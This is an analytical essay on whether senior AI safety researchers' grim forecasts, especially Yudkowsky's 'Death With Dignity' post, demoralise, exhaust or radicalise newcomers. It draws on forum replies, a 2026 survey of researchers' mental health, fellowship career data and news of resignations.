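The scale is more useful for comparing work across disagreements. Christiano disliked most of the post's wording and disagreed with most of its factual claims, but he liked this part. Suppose Yudkowsky puts the risk of doom at 99% and Christiano puts it at 20%, and somebody then solves a problem that both consider very important. Christiano's estimate might fall to 10% and Yudkowsky's to 98%. On this scale they agree about how much the solution achieved, because the odds of survival have roughly doubled in both cases, even though one risk has halved and the other has barely moved. Another commenter imagined the survivors of a plane crash swimming west towards a shore they can't see. An optimist thinks it is a few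 miles away and a pessimist thinks it is a thousand, but they can agree on how far they have swum.

The points may also help a pessimist choose between plans. One commenter said that someone who sees a 0% chance of survival under every plan can't rank plans by their chance of success, but may still be able to tell which is more dignified, meaning closer to what sane people who cared would do. The commenter compared this to tidying up a computer program when nobody knows where the bugs are.

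None of this gives anyone a reason to care about the points. A researcher who wants people to live may get little satisfaction from progress that will probably save nobody. One reader thought the points would motivate people by replacing a goal outside their control, saving the world, with one they could achieve, dying with dignity. Another replied that people want to solve problems and that nobody is interested in working on dying with dignity. A third reader said they were interested in working on it.

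### Replies that accept the odds

The best-known reply came from AI_WAIFU, who began by swearing at the post and felt that aiming for dignity amounted to giving up. AI_WAIFU thought people fight less hard for dignity than for something they actually want, such as a volcano lair, and expected the post to push readers into "ineffective doomerism". AI_WAIFU suggested instead thinking carefully, making a plan, playing some rousing anime music and getting to work.

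AI_WAIFU didn't argue that alignment was easier than Yudkowsky thought, so the objection would apply even if his estimate were right. One commenter defended Yudkowsky with the story of someone who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be so valuable. Evidence grows that time travel is impossible, but the stakes seem too high to quit, so the inventor never switches to something feasible, such as a flying car. The commenter added that lying to keep up morale makes no sense in an intellectual fight. The story is a fair warning about where determination can lead, but AI_WAIFU hadn't asked anyone to lie or ignore the evidence.

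Jeffrey Ladish made the same kind of objection in more detail in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He assumed for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. He thought his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's, but he wanted a different mindset. "Dying with dignity" made him think of a terminally ill patient who has accepted death, which he found demotivating and depressing.

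Ladish took his alternative from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, where an "out" is a card that could still save a losing player. Suppose a player has 40 cards left in her deck and will lose next turn unless she draws one of two particular cards, which gives her a 5% chance. She gains nothing by losing more slowly, so she should assume she will draw one of the two and make the moves that would let her win with it. She knows she will probably lose, but she keeps trying until the game is over. Ladish wanted AI safety researchers to feel like this player, and he thought people could stay hopeful while acknowledging grim probabilities.

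Commenters noted that a card player can often work out what her outs are, while nobody knows what would save humanity from AI. One recommended imagining someone screaming "you do not know all your outs" until the lesson sank in. Ladish agreed that finding outs was very hard and said he currently knew of none. Playing to one's outs might therefore mean spending most of one's time looking for them. This makes the comparison less motivating, since the card player can keep going partly because she knows exactly what she is hoping for.

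Raemon, who helps run LessWrong, agreed that "die with dignity" was a bad slogan but doubted that Ladish's was better. He suspected that readers liked Ladish's because it was less depressing, not because it directed them to anything useful. Another commenter asked whether it contained some subtle denial. A third preferred Yudkowsky's version, arguing that people who accept early that they will probably die are less likely to panic for the first time just before dangerous AI arrives.

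Ladish was very confident that the dignity framing was counterproductive for him, somewhat confident that his alternative helped him and people like him, and not very confident that it would suit people in general. He also said a leading alignment researcher had told him the day before that Yudkowsky's constant talk of every plan failing had hurt their own motivation. This shows that the effect can reach experienced people with plenty of information of their own. Ladish was sure the effect was real but unsure how large it was.

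Newcomers could also wonder whether MIRI itself was still trying. In *Transcript*, a Q&A that followed Yudkowsky's appearance on the podcast Bankless, the host Ryan Sean Adams quoted a line he attributed to a MIRI executive, "We've given up hope, but not the fight," and asked whether it was still possible to fight without hope. In 2022 a commenter had suggested almost the same sentence as possible reassurance, and another had replied that aiming to "die with more dignity" did feel like giving up the fight in some senses. Bensinger disagreed, writing that he had been very pessimistic when he entered the field, so a little more gloom wasn't going to stop him from trying to win.

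### Crisis fatigue

Some readers disputed the odds. Three weeks after Yudkowsky's post, *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood* complained that the pessimists were discouraging the people who might help. It was fairly optimistic about AI but treated the danger as serious enough to deserve attention, and it assumed a 25% chance of doom for the sake of argument.

The writer's argument starts from crisis fatigue. The news is full of crises, so people have to ration their concern, and they will ignore a crisis that is unlikely, has minor consequences, or can't be prevented. The writer concluded that people have a reason to act only if the chance of doom is above 5% when nobody acts and below 95% when somebody does. The writer was unsure what to say to pessimists who honestly put the second figure above 95%, but begged everyone else not to exaggerate.

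These limits roughly describe when people pay attention, but they are a poor test of whether work is worthwhile, which depends on how much the work lowers the chance of doom. If that chance is 99% without action and 96% with it, the case fails the writer's test, although acting would save 240 million lives in expectation. If the chance is 50% either way, the case passes, although acting would achieve nothing. One commenter came close to this second case, giving humanity a 15% chance of avoiding doom "action or no action" because they couldn't see who would act or how. A modest p(doom) can therefore discourage people as much as an extreme one if they are also told that nothing anyone does will change it. The writer seems to have recognised the value of small improvements too, since the essay ends by arguing that a fraction of a percent would be worth trillions of future lives.

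The writer also suspected that the pessimists had talked themselves into their estimates. Optimists kept suggesting reasons why things might be fine, from government regulation to a big red stop button, and the pessimists rebutted each one to show that the danger was real. The writer thought the pessimists kept dismissing every proposal even after the optimists had accepted the danger. The writer wanted people to pursue many approaches at once.

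Commenters answered that the pessimists had examined these ideas hoping to find something that worked, and that a high p(doom) affects which work is worth doing. One of them wrote that if alignment is five times as hard as people hope, a shotgun may work, but if it is 100,000 times as hard, researchers will need a laser. Persuading someone to abandon a hopeless approach may free them to do something better. The same commenter warned that the critic might be too confident, that the field might discard wrong but useful ideas too early, and that a few researchers might become so discouraged that they quit. The writer agreed with nearly all of this and said it was now clearer why the problem was so hard.

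This exchange suggests that students who hear why one approach will fail can move to another, but those who hear that every approach will fail have no alternative to try. The second kind of talk had reportedly hurt the researcher Ladish spoke to.

### What readers of the post reported

Many comments on Yudkowsky's post describe how it affected people. One reader said it had brought them to tears. Another said he couldn't face reality without feeling terrible and was going drinking. A third found the post extremely depressing and wondered whether to live for pleasure. One commenter had heard from three people who had each lost most of a day or more trying to stop thinking about it. Others weren't distressed themselves but expected the post to demotivate some readers. One of them still thought Yudkowsky was right to publish it, because stating one's beliefs honestly was worth the harm.

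A final-year computer science student at MIT gave the clearest report of harm. The student and two friends had all seriously considered working on AI, but the post persuaded two of them, including the student, not to work on AI or alignment. The student reasoned that if Yudkowsky was right, there was no hope, so they could only hope that he was wrong and that the problem was easy or not real.

Christiano replied that many people in the field, including a plurality of those with meaningful experience of AI, disagreed with Yudkowsky's basic outlook and thought he was wildly overconfident. He said the student's conclusion made sense only for someone whose interest in AI safety came mainly from deferring to Yudkowsky, and he advised such a person to stop deferring. Bensinger added that a low chance of success was not the same as none. The student's decision may not have been as final as it sounded,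 because later in the thread the student was still choosing between a cryptocurrency start-up and a master's degree in AI.

Other readers reported the opposite effect. One was persuaded by the post to try to solve alignment, and planned to start by thinking about it for four days. They expected it to remain a hobby, since they lived in Europe and knew of no suitable organisations there. A second reader decided they couldn't leave the problem to the experts and said the post had not demotivated them. A third said they had decided to reorient their life somewhat radically. A fourth felt calmer and thanked Yudkowsky for being frank.

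A later commenter who had talked with new people in the field said they wouldn't be surprised if most of those who entered alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of this post. Another thought that quite unlikely. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, didn't know whether it was most of them, but he had heard newcomers cite this post more often than any other.

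These accounts show that grim statements demotivate some people but not others. They can't show which response is more common, because people chose whether to comment. Suppose the post led 200 readers to give up and 50 to start work. If one in fifty of those who gave up left a comment, and one in five of those who started did, the thread would contain four discouraged readers and ten inspired ones. The thread could also overrepresent discouraged readers, since distressed people may be especially keen to object. Habryka's evidence has a similar problem, because he meets newcomers who joined the field but seldom meets people who read the post and went elsewhere.

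The comments also record what people felt or planned within days of reading, and planning to spend four days on alignment is very different from making a career of it. Surveys of hopelessness in the field come closer to measuring how common the harm is, and experiments on alarming messages about other dangers can separate the effects of the messages from people's prior attitudes.

Still, the testimony gives a clue about what motivated the people who started work. They mostly mentioned learning that the situation was dire and that the experts had no solution, which made their own help seem more necessary. Few of them credited the idea of dying with dignity, which was the critics' main objection. A senior researcher who said plainly that nobody had a workable plan, and left out the talk of dying, might have recruited many of the same people with less harm to the others. But some of the distressed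 readers were reacting to the odds themselves, and different wording would have helped them less.

### Trying several framings

Bensinger said he loved both the post and AI_WAIFU's reply, and thought they suited different people. He thought someone who follows AI_WAIFU may lose sight of reality, while someone who tries to die with dignity may lose motivation. He advised readers to try different attitudes and keep whichever worked, since each person is the leading expert on themselves, or at least best placed to become it. He noted that people already get conflicting advice about whether to keep their mood independent of how grim the world is or to feel the emotions that match reality.

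The same person may also need different framings at different times. In a comment on Ladish's post, Bensinger wrote that going through something like a period of mourning had been important for him, and that he remembered it most strongly from October 2017. But he didn't think mourning was the right mood for his daily tasks, and he expected many people to work better with Ladish's framing once they had absorbed Yudkowsky's warnings.

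The reader testimony supports Bensinger's claim that people differ, since the same text left one reader in tears and another calm. His advice is also useful to someone who already has a grim view and needs to live with it. It is less convincing as an answer to the charge that senior researchers harm junior ones, because the speaker chooses the framing in which a newcomer first hears that everyone will probably die. Another commenter thought that people who found the dignity mindset harmful wouldn't use it, and recommended that everyone try it for an hour or two. But the three people who spent most of a day trying to get the post out of their heads evidently couldn't stop thinking about it when they wanted to.

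The advice also doesn't change the reader's estimate of the odds of survival, as Bensinger intended. It can help someone who believes that survival is unlikely and dislikes the word "dignity". It helps much less for someone like Kosoy, who said she might have stopped working on the problem if the odds had been low enough, and who kept going because she thought they were better.

Yudkowsky himself thought some people would work better if they were more hopeful. At the end of the post, he told readers who wanted someone else to decide for them that plenty of serious people thought advanced AI was thirty years away and that there was lots of time. He expected those who found this persuasive to be "happier, more productive, and less disruptive" if they kept believing it.

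## Whether pessimism drives people out or keeps them from entering

A researcher who feels hopeless after reading a grim forecast may still stay in the field. The field loses people only if discouraged researchers leave or potential recruits decide not to join, and Garfinkel worried about both. Nobody has counted either group well, though there is more evidence about people already in the field.

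### The 2026 survey

The best data come from a survey that Spencer Greenberg described on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers in problems such as AI risk. Greenberg founded ClearerThinking.org, a website that offers psychological tools. His team surveyed people working on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and building the effective altruism community. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him in June 2026, put the number of respondents at about 80. Greenberg gave a range of about 60 to 110, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway through. Respondents were typically between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

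Of these people, 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving because of psychological difficulties, and 52% said the difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately. Respondents selected a median of six difficulties from a list. The most common were trouble switching off from work (68%), imposter syndrome, a secret fear of not being good enough (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%), and anxiety or worry (54%). Far fewer (29%) selected the answer that combined hopelessness with depression. Very few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

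The survey wasn't designed to find out whether senior researchers were to blame. Greenberg said his team had asked whether people experienced psychological challenges in their work, how big these were, what kind they were, and what had helped. None of those questions was about causes, let alone other people's public statements. He also didn't explain, when he introduced the survey, how his team had found the respondents. A survey about psychological difficulties may mostly attract people who have some, while people in the worst state may already have left the field. Even with a random sample of 80, the margin of error would put the true share of people who had considered leaving anywhere from about 34% to 56%.

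Still, hopelessness can explain only some of these cases. Even if all of the 29% who reported hopelessness or depression were among the 45% who had considered cutting back or leaving, the remaining 16 percentage points, more than a third of those who had considered it, would represent people who must have had some other difficulty in mind. This assumes that the same people answered both questions, which is only roughly true, but the real overlap is probably smaller than this maximum.

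Many of these respondents couldn't stop working, although critics of public pessimism mostly expect it to make people stop trying. One wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough". Another had swung between working frantically and being deeply burnt out. Therapists who treat people working on existential risk told Rodriguez about patients in a constant state of low-grade emergency, which often turned into burnout over time. The triggers Rodriguez listed include an impressive new model, bad news about regulation, and a blog post or interview in which somebody says AI will arrive even sooner than they had thought. A senior researcher's forecast could therefore drive someone out by making the work seem too urgent to rest from. That person might report burnout or guilt without feeling hopeless.

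The therapists also described patients who closely fit the critics' account. These patients had begun to feel that nothing they did mattered because everyone was doomed anyway. The therapists said this feeling grew as patients realised the problem was harder than they had thought, which they might have learned from a pessimist or from trying to solve it.

A couple of respondents complained that the survey had no option for saying that the work had improved their mental health. Hopelessness had been one of their biggest problems, and working on the risks had largely resolved it. Greenberg found this plausible because one of the most effective treatments for depression is to get people doing things again. If he is right, a frightened student who stays out of the field may feel worse than one who joins.

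### Strain from the job itself

In August 2026, users of the Effective Altruism Forum discussed whether the threat of extinction contributed much to these results. One commenter thought that young academics, who also work long hours and compete for status, might be just as unhappy. The commenter used an AI model to find comparable figures, some of which appear below.

| Difficulty | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
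|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns (6,320 PhD students) |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts (302 Australian PhD students) |
| Anxiety | 54%, including worry | 17% had clinically significant symptoms (15,626 PhD students) |
| Depression | 29%, including hopelessness | 24% had clinically significant symptoms (the same 15,626) |
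| Loneliness | 32%, including isolation | 24% were severely or very severely lonely (222 doctoral researchers in Berlin, during the pandemic) |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45%, including cutting back | 51% had considered leaving over work-related mental health concerns (7,600 postdocs) |

The commenter suggested that AI safety had reproduced a familiar kind of high-pressure workplace, with poor boundaries, perfectionism and uncertain careers. People in the field also have a motive to overlook this, because it is more flattering to blame their distress on the fate of the world than on bad working hours.

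The two columns measure different things, so small gaps between them mean little. Ticking "anxiety or worry" is a much lower threshold than having clinically significant symptoms. If anything, the table may understate how badly academics are doing, since about a quarter of the PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression, while Greenberg found few people with a disorder of that kind.

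Another commenter replied that academia was a poor comparison because it is notorious for bad pay, insecure jobs and a surplus of PhDs. AI safety is comparatively well funded, the commenter argued, so if its workers are as distressed as academics, the subject itself must be adding to their distress. The commenter likened this effect to compassion fatigue and vicarious trauma, which affect people whose work exposes them to other people's suffering.

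That reply is weaker if AI safety jobs are also insecure, and many are for newcomers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research fellowships in 2026. One 2025 estimate put the full-time staff of self-described AI safety organisations at about 1,100. The true figure may be a few thousand higher, but even then the programmes are producing new researchers quickly for a field of this size. Most of these fellowships last only a few months, after which fellows have to apply for something else.

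*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* traced 647 fellowship alumni and found that 21.5% had completed more than one fellowship and 11.1% did another one afterwards. At MATS, one of the most prestigious programmes, only 6.9% did another afterwards, but many of its fellows continue on temporary funding. MATS followed one group of 18 fellows for five months after such an extension. About a third were doing independent research, 22% were in PhD programmes, around 17% worked at established organisations, and around 17% were unemployed.

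MATS also reports that about 80% of its alumni are still in AI safety. This makes it hard to argue that despair is driving large numbers of people out of the field, but it doesn't show that alumni have found stable jobs, because someone who goes from a fellowship to a grant and then to another fellowship still counts as having stayed.

The comparison with academia therefore shows only that ordinary insecurity could cause most of this distress. The rates would look similar whether AI safety had the same job strain as academia or less job strain plus some fear of extinction. Comparing people working on AI with people in animal welfare within Greenberg's survey would be more informative. People in animal welfare also carry a heavy moral burden, often in similar organisations, but their work doesn't require them to believe that everyone may soon die. However, the survey is too small for this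 comparison. If 14 of 40 people working on AI and 9 of 40 in animal welfare reported hopelessness, the difference could easily be due to chance.

One case shows how the explanations can overlap. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, an August 2026 post, draws on a summer at Constellation, a San Francisco Bay Area workplace shared by people from many AI safety organisations. A resident of one programme there arrived well connected and fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field, but quickly burned out, moved back towards a more conventional career, and gave up some of the AI safety work they had already been doing.

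The writer doubted that workload alone explained this. The resident already found it hard to separate work from private life, and people in the Bay Area scene talked about AI safety at lunch, at home and at parties. Other residents had senior colleagues who communicated poorly and didn't make their expectations clear. A senior programme manager suggested that people burn out even without working the longest hours because the moral stakes make it hard to disengage. Pessimism could make disengaging even harder, since a higher p(doom) makes a free evening harder to justify. But better managers and some friends outside the field might have helped the resident regardless of how likely doom was.

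### Alarm at the AI and alarm at what colleagues say

Some people leave because they are frightened by AI itself, rather than by a senior colleague's opinion of it. On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times reported growing psychological strain among people who develop AI and test its safety. A Korean newspaper summarised the report in 이 (2026), *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"). According to that summary, several employees of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced models from outside the companies, had taken leave or received professional counselling. Four people familiar with the matter pointed to the intense testing before new models came out and to the technology itself, which was spreading faster than expected and rapidly becoming more capable. The rest of the headline says that developers are taking sick leave and quitting one after another.

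Neither of those explanations involves a senior researcher's forecast. The first is ordinary overwork. In the second, professional testers see for themselves what new models can do, so they might be alarmed even if every well-known pessimist kept quiet. The report is also weak evidence of how common such distress is, because "several" employees could be a small or large share of the staff.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic two weeks earlier also seems to have been prompted by alarm at the AI itself. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report that he left over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon, who is 27 and had previously worked at OpenAI, then told the BBC that unless development slowed soon, there was "a strong chance" that humanity would end in the near term. He added that people still at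 Anthropic were frightened too, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). Having worked at two leading companies, he had plenty of his own experience to draw on in addition to other people's opinions.

Even so, the two kinds of alarm are hard to separate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Coxon's announcement came one day after Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's top scientist, warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports Pachocki's belief that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". The dates alone are weak evidence that the senior warning prompted the junior resignation, because few people decide to quit overnight and both men were probably reacting to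 the same rapid progress.

Alarm can also spread from junior to senior people. Hubinger stated his estimate of the risk in response to Coxon's resignation. In July, before Coxon resigned, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development. If new models frighten senior and junior researchers at the same time, junior distress will rise as senior forecasts get worse, even if no junior researcher reads the forecasts.

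Resigning from a company isn't always giving up, since some people who quit in protest may go on to do more about the risk. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) describes two departures in one week in February. An OpenAI researcher left citing ethical concerns, and an Anthropic researcher left partly to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves". The second sounds more like a loss to the field, though the poetry may also serve as a warning.

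Only a few accounts trace distress to one person's statement. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a collection of resources last updated in April 2023, notes that many people posted emotional strategies for facing doom after Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" got everyone talking about the subject. Many readers evidently needed to cope, but the people who wrote these posts had stayed in the community and were trying to help others stay too.

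### The belief that recruits people also strains them

In the forum discussion of Greenberg's survey, another commenter pointed out that the same belief motivates people and makes them anxious. They change careers and work hard because they believe that things could go catastrophically wrong and that too few people are working on the problem. A senior researcher who conveys this belief vividly may therefore both recruit people and exhaust them.

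These effects may come at different times. Rodriguez remembers a high when she first became convinced that existential risks were real, because she had learned something important and could do something about it. The therapists she spoke to said this was fairly common. Greenberg said that special knowledge about the fate of the world is attractive, gives life meaning and connects people to a community. The chronic sense of emergency tends to come later. A university group that judges a grim talk by how many new members it brings in might therefore miss harm that appears a few years later.

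The invented figures below show why neither count is enough. They follow the same pool of students in three situations.

| Situation | Enter the field | Leave within three years | Still there | Share of entrants who leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers say little about the odds | 20 | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Grim forecasts recruit and exhaust people | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Grim forecasts put people off at the start | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10% |

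The second situation leaves the field with the most researchers and the third with the fewest, but a survey of only people who had entered the field would make the second look worst and the third look best. In the second, though, twenty people rearranged their lives for a career they then abandoned. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how much good they did before leaving and what condition they were in when they left.

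The common cause also undermines the most obvious study, a survey testing whether people who read grim forecasts more often feel more hopeless. Believing that the stakes are high could explain such a link by making people both read more forecasts and feel worse, even if the forecasts had no effect. Anxiety can also lead people to read forecasts, since frightened people often keep checking on whatever frightens them. Greenberg guessed that at least 97% of the time, a stressful article only reminds readers of a danger they already knew about. If he is right, many forecasts change how often people think about doom more than how likely they believe it is.

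### People who are missing from the data

Anyone whom pessimism keeps from entering the field will be missing from surveys of people working on existential risk and from studies of fellowship alumni. The 647 people in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* had all completed a fellowship and listed it on LinkedIn. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses answers from 123 alumni, but describes its survey as opt-in and heavily skewed towards engaged and successful people.

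People who join and then leave are only slightly easier to find than people who never join. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* points out that a programme can easily count applications, completed fellowships and career changes, but someone who quits six months later still counts as a success. The people who remain are likely to be those who tolerate grim talk best, so asking them whether pessimism is harmful would probably understate the harm.

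Application numbers avoid part of this problem because they include people who never get in. The published figures are mostly acceptance rates, which suggest that demand for places has been growing. MATS accepted about 15% of applicants in around 2024 and 4 to 7% more recently, so applicants per place have risen from about 7 to between 14 and 25. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* puts acceptance at 1 to 5% for programmes like Pivotal's, and typically around 3% for Pivotal itself.

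Senior researchers became much gloomier over roughly the same period, so their pessimism clearly hasn't stopped people from applying. It may even have led to more applications. But AI also became far more famous, and the field gained more programmes, several of which one person can apply to. Applications might have grown faster or more slowly without the grim forecasts.

Long queues of applicants also reduce the loss to the field when someone stays away. Suppose 1,000 people would apply for 30 places, and a grim forecast puts off 100 of them at random. On average, three of those 100 would have won a place. The programme will still fill all 30 places, so it loses only the difference in ability between those three people and the next three on the list. The loss is larger if the forecast mainly discourages the strongest candidates, who may have the best alternatives. It is also larger for senior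 jobs, because organisations want people who can work almost independently and there is no long queue of them.

People who explain why they hesitated or turned away usually give reasons other than senior researchers' pessimism. In 2022 a computer science student at MIT blamed Yudkowsky's post, but accounts like that are rare. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, a psychotherapist's collection of disguised cases, describes Ezra, a recent graduate who was intimidated by how talented everyone in the field seemed. After many organisations rejected him, he sadly took a job elsewhere to pay his bills. Bella, another case, was anxious because nobody knew how to align advanced AI or how much time was left, and her own therapist made the anxiety worse by treating it as irrational.

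A third case shows that dismissive experts can discourage people too. Francesca, an academic computer scientist, found the arguments for existential risk convincing. But many leading machine learning researchers saw people who worried about it as weirdos, and the social pressure sometimes made her doubt that the problem was serious. Optimists are presumably responsible for discouraging people like Francesca if pessimists are responsible for the students they frighten away.

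Newcomers also complain about how the community treats them. One, commenting on the therapist's post, wrote that constant criticism could be demotivating and that the community felt much less supportive than other technical fields, which had made them question whether to work in AI safety. In a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, someone with more than twenty years in public health wrote that several people had told them that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for the field.

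None of these newcomers mentions a senior researcher's pessimism. This is some evidence that such pessimism seldom keeps people out of the field, but the people who write these comments still read AI safety forums. Someone who had concluded that everything was hopeless would have less reason to visit those forums.

Organisers of introductory courses could reach some of the people who never entered the field, because they have contact details for everyone who signed up, including those who never applied for anything afterwards. A year later, they could ask these people what they are doing and why. They should ask this open question before mentioning pessimism, or some respondents will blame it because the organisers brought it up.

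## Whether pessimism pushes newcomers toward rash strategies

Critics fear that some newcomers who stay in the field despite a grim forecast will reason that humanity is doomed by default, so they have nothing to lose and anything is worth trying. These newcomers might pursue a research idea that more experienced people have rejected, attempt a reckless publicity stunt or, in the worst case, turn to violence.

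### What people can lose when the odds are bad

This reasoning works only if humanity has no chance without the desperate plan. If humanity has even a small chance, the plan can reduce that chance by using up money and talent or by discrediting everyone else who works on the problem.

Suppose humanity's chance of survival is p without a plan, and trying the plan would cut the chance of surviving by other means by a fifth, to 0.8p. If the plan succeeds with probability q, the new chance of survival is q + (1 − q) × 0.8p. The plan helps only if this is larger than p, and the table shows how large q must be.

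| Chance of survival without the plan | Chance of success the plan needs |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 16.7% |
| 10% | more than 2.2% |
| 1% | more than 0.2% |
| 0.1% | more than 0.02% |
| 0% | anything above 0% |

The critics are right that pessimism lowers the bar for accepting a plan. A plan with a 1% chance of success would be foolish for someone who puts survival at 50% but could look sensible to someone who puts it at 1%. The bar disappears only in the last row, so Yudkowsky's loose talk of "0%" was risky for readers who might take it literally. These figures also measure only survival, leaving out the people a plan would hurt and the moral rules against hurting them.

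Nobody can consistently be certain of doom and also believe that an available plan might prevent it. This undermines an argument sometimes made online, that anyone who puts p(doom) at 100% should accept any plan with some chance of success. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* adds that a bad situation can always get worse. A rise in the probability of extinction from 98% to 99% halves the chance of survival.

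### Yudkowsky's warnings in 2022

Yudkowsky discusses desperate schemes at length in "Death With Dignity". An imaginary reader has a clever plan and asks whether to act as if it will work, since everyone will die otherwise. Yudkowsky says no, partly because people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet another discouraging fact, they assume it away on the same grounds. If each assumption independently has a one in ten chance of being true, someone who makes three of them is planning for a world that has only a one in a thousand chance of being the real one.

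He also thought that if humanity survived, it would be through luck that nobody had foreseen, and that only people with realistic plans would be able to use it. Someone who had bet everything on one miracle would probably miss a different one. He thought desperate schemes usually do harm, because they come from people who answer objections by saying that everyone is doomed anyway, and because they take resources from more realistic work.

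Ladish's card player, who assumes she will draw the card she needs, comes close to doing what Yudkowsky warned against. This is reasonable for her because she knows the card is in the deck, has nothing to gain by playing safe, and makes the assumption only once. A researcher with a pet theory of alignment rarely knows that any of these conditions holds for their own work.

Yudkowsky's rule of thumb was that if a plan in such a difficult field looks 40% likely to work, "it has a 0% chance of working in real life". This is a useful warning against overconfidence, but it doesn't help a newcomer choose between plans. Earlier in the same post, he dismissed the established research programmes too. A reader who believed all of this could reasonably wonder why a careful plan was better than a wild one if neither had any chance of working. His answer was the dignity points, which many readers found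 hard to care about.

He also claimed that pessimism gave him less reason to break ethical rules. People are tempted to do something terrible when they think it will save the world, and he expected such plans to fail like all the others. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he wrote. He concluded that he was relatively safe to be around, though less safe than somebody who had no idea what was coming.

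The argument that a terrible plan would fail protects people only as long as they believe it, and a desperate person may think they have found an exception. Yudkowsky raised this possibility and said he would recognise that desperation was fooling him and refuse, but he doubted that everyone could do the same. If you suggest robbing a bank to help the poor, he wrote, some people think of the damage to trust and the chance of getting caught, while others see only the money reaching the poor. He told the second group to stop calculating consequences and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

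His imaginary questioner then remarked that some of his self-proclaimed fans didn't seem safe to be around. Yudkowsky replied that he had failed to teach them whatever he knew, and that in hindsight he would have warned them not to try. This admission matters because his fans are presumably among the people most likely to believe his forecast.

He still thought it was right to speak plainly. He accepted that some people might do unhelpful things after "overhearing sane conversations", but he thought there were no plans left for their panic to disrupt. He told readers not to run through the streets wailing about doom, because others would then associate the belief with people who can't control their emotions.

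The claim that there was nothing left to disrupt is less plausible now than when it was made. By 2026, Yudkowsky's organisation had drafted a treaty that would put the specialised chips used for large AI systems under international supervision. Such a treaty needs support from governments and the public, and a panicked follower could damage that support.

### Distrust of institutions

A newcomer is more likely to consider desperate plans after concluding that ordinary ones, such as persuading governments, are hopeless. AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued in *Intergenerational trauma impeding cooperative existential safety efforts* (2022) that older people in the field were encouraging this conclusion. He drew on conversations with about 100 people aged 30 or over who had worried about AI risk "before it was cool". Mainstream intellectuals and institutions had ignored or scoffed at them,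 and at least 30 people he knew had responded by giving up on those institutions altogether.

Critch thought these people passed their distrust on to worried young people at community events. He wrote that, as a result, newcomers missed out on trusting relationships that could have helped humanity make better decisions about AI, and small groups formed that were highly hostile to the rest of the world and to each other.

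He thought the older people had made the fundamental attribution error, which means explaining someone's behaviour by their fixed character when it depends on their circumstances. Institutions that ignored the risk when AI was weak might listen once it was strong. He added that it can be healthy to walk away from a person who keeps treating you badly, but nobody can leave humanity for a different one. He suggested politely repeating something about AI risk that had been badly received five or ten years earlier, to see whether anyone new took an interest. He advised newcomers whom an older person tells to give up that perhaps they shouldn't, and that they should ask themselves whether that person's experiences could turn out differently for them.

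One commenter replied that the older generation had learned from experience. In most causes, the commenter argued, young people start out expecting to change large institutions and later settle for much less, and governments' response to covid gave further reason for doubt. The commenter also denied that anyone tells newcomers to give up, saying that experienced researchers usually mean that a newcomer's first idea for solving alignment runs into a fundamental obstacle. When the newcomer suggests a few patches that don't get past it, the useful advice, in the commenter's view, is to stop proposing solutions and try to understand the problem. Even if that is all experienced researchers mean, a discouraged student could easily hear it as "there is nothing you can do".

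Critch answered that AI differs from causes such as animal welfare because the facts, and with them the public discussion, would change drastically over the next ten years. He claimed only that the 30 or so people he had in mind had too little faith that the discussion could change, and didn't promise that it would catch up in time. The commenter partly accepted this but pointed out that changing institutions is much harder than changing what people talk about, as the climate movement had found. Someone else, though, had concluded from covid that governments were easier to influence than expected.

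Critch gives stronger evidence that the older people were distrustful than that their distrust spread. He counted the people who had adopted the attitude, but he didn't say how many young people had picked it up, and he described none of the hostile groups. The older people also had limited evidence for their view. Another commenter complained that the field had put nearly all its money and labour into research, and said they had asked around and found no one doing activism full time. If that was right, many people had concluded that the public wouldn't listen, though no one had seriously tried to reach it.

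Yudkowsky's later experience partly supported Critch. In 2022 he had written that in the end nobody would listen to the people who understood the danger. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he recalls telling the politicians behind a proposed national ban on new data centres that an AI built in another country could kill people just as easily. They later added limits on exporting chips to countries without similar rules. He was amazed that he had plausibly had any effect, and found politicians sometimes much more sensible than he had expected.

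### Threats and violence in 2025 and 2026

In two cases, people who campaigned or wrote about the dangers of AI apparently turned towards violence. *You can't trust violence* is by an advocate who called AI companies in 2025 to warn their security teams about Sam Kirchner, a former leader of the protest group Stop AI. According to the advocate, Kirchner had disappeared after indicating that he might intend violence against OpenAI. The post is one person's account, and it describes a threat but no attack. Kirchner was an activist, and the post doesn't trace his behaviour to anything a senior researcher said. His group had an explicit policy of nonviolence, and its members liked to cite a book on why nonviolence works.

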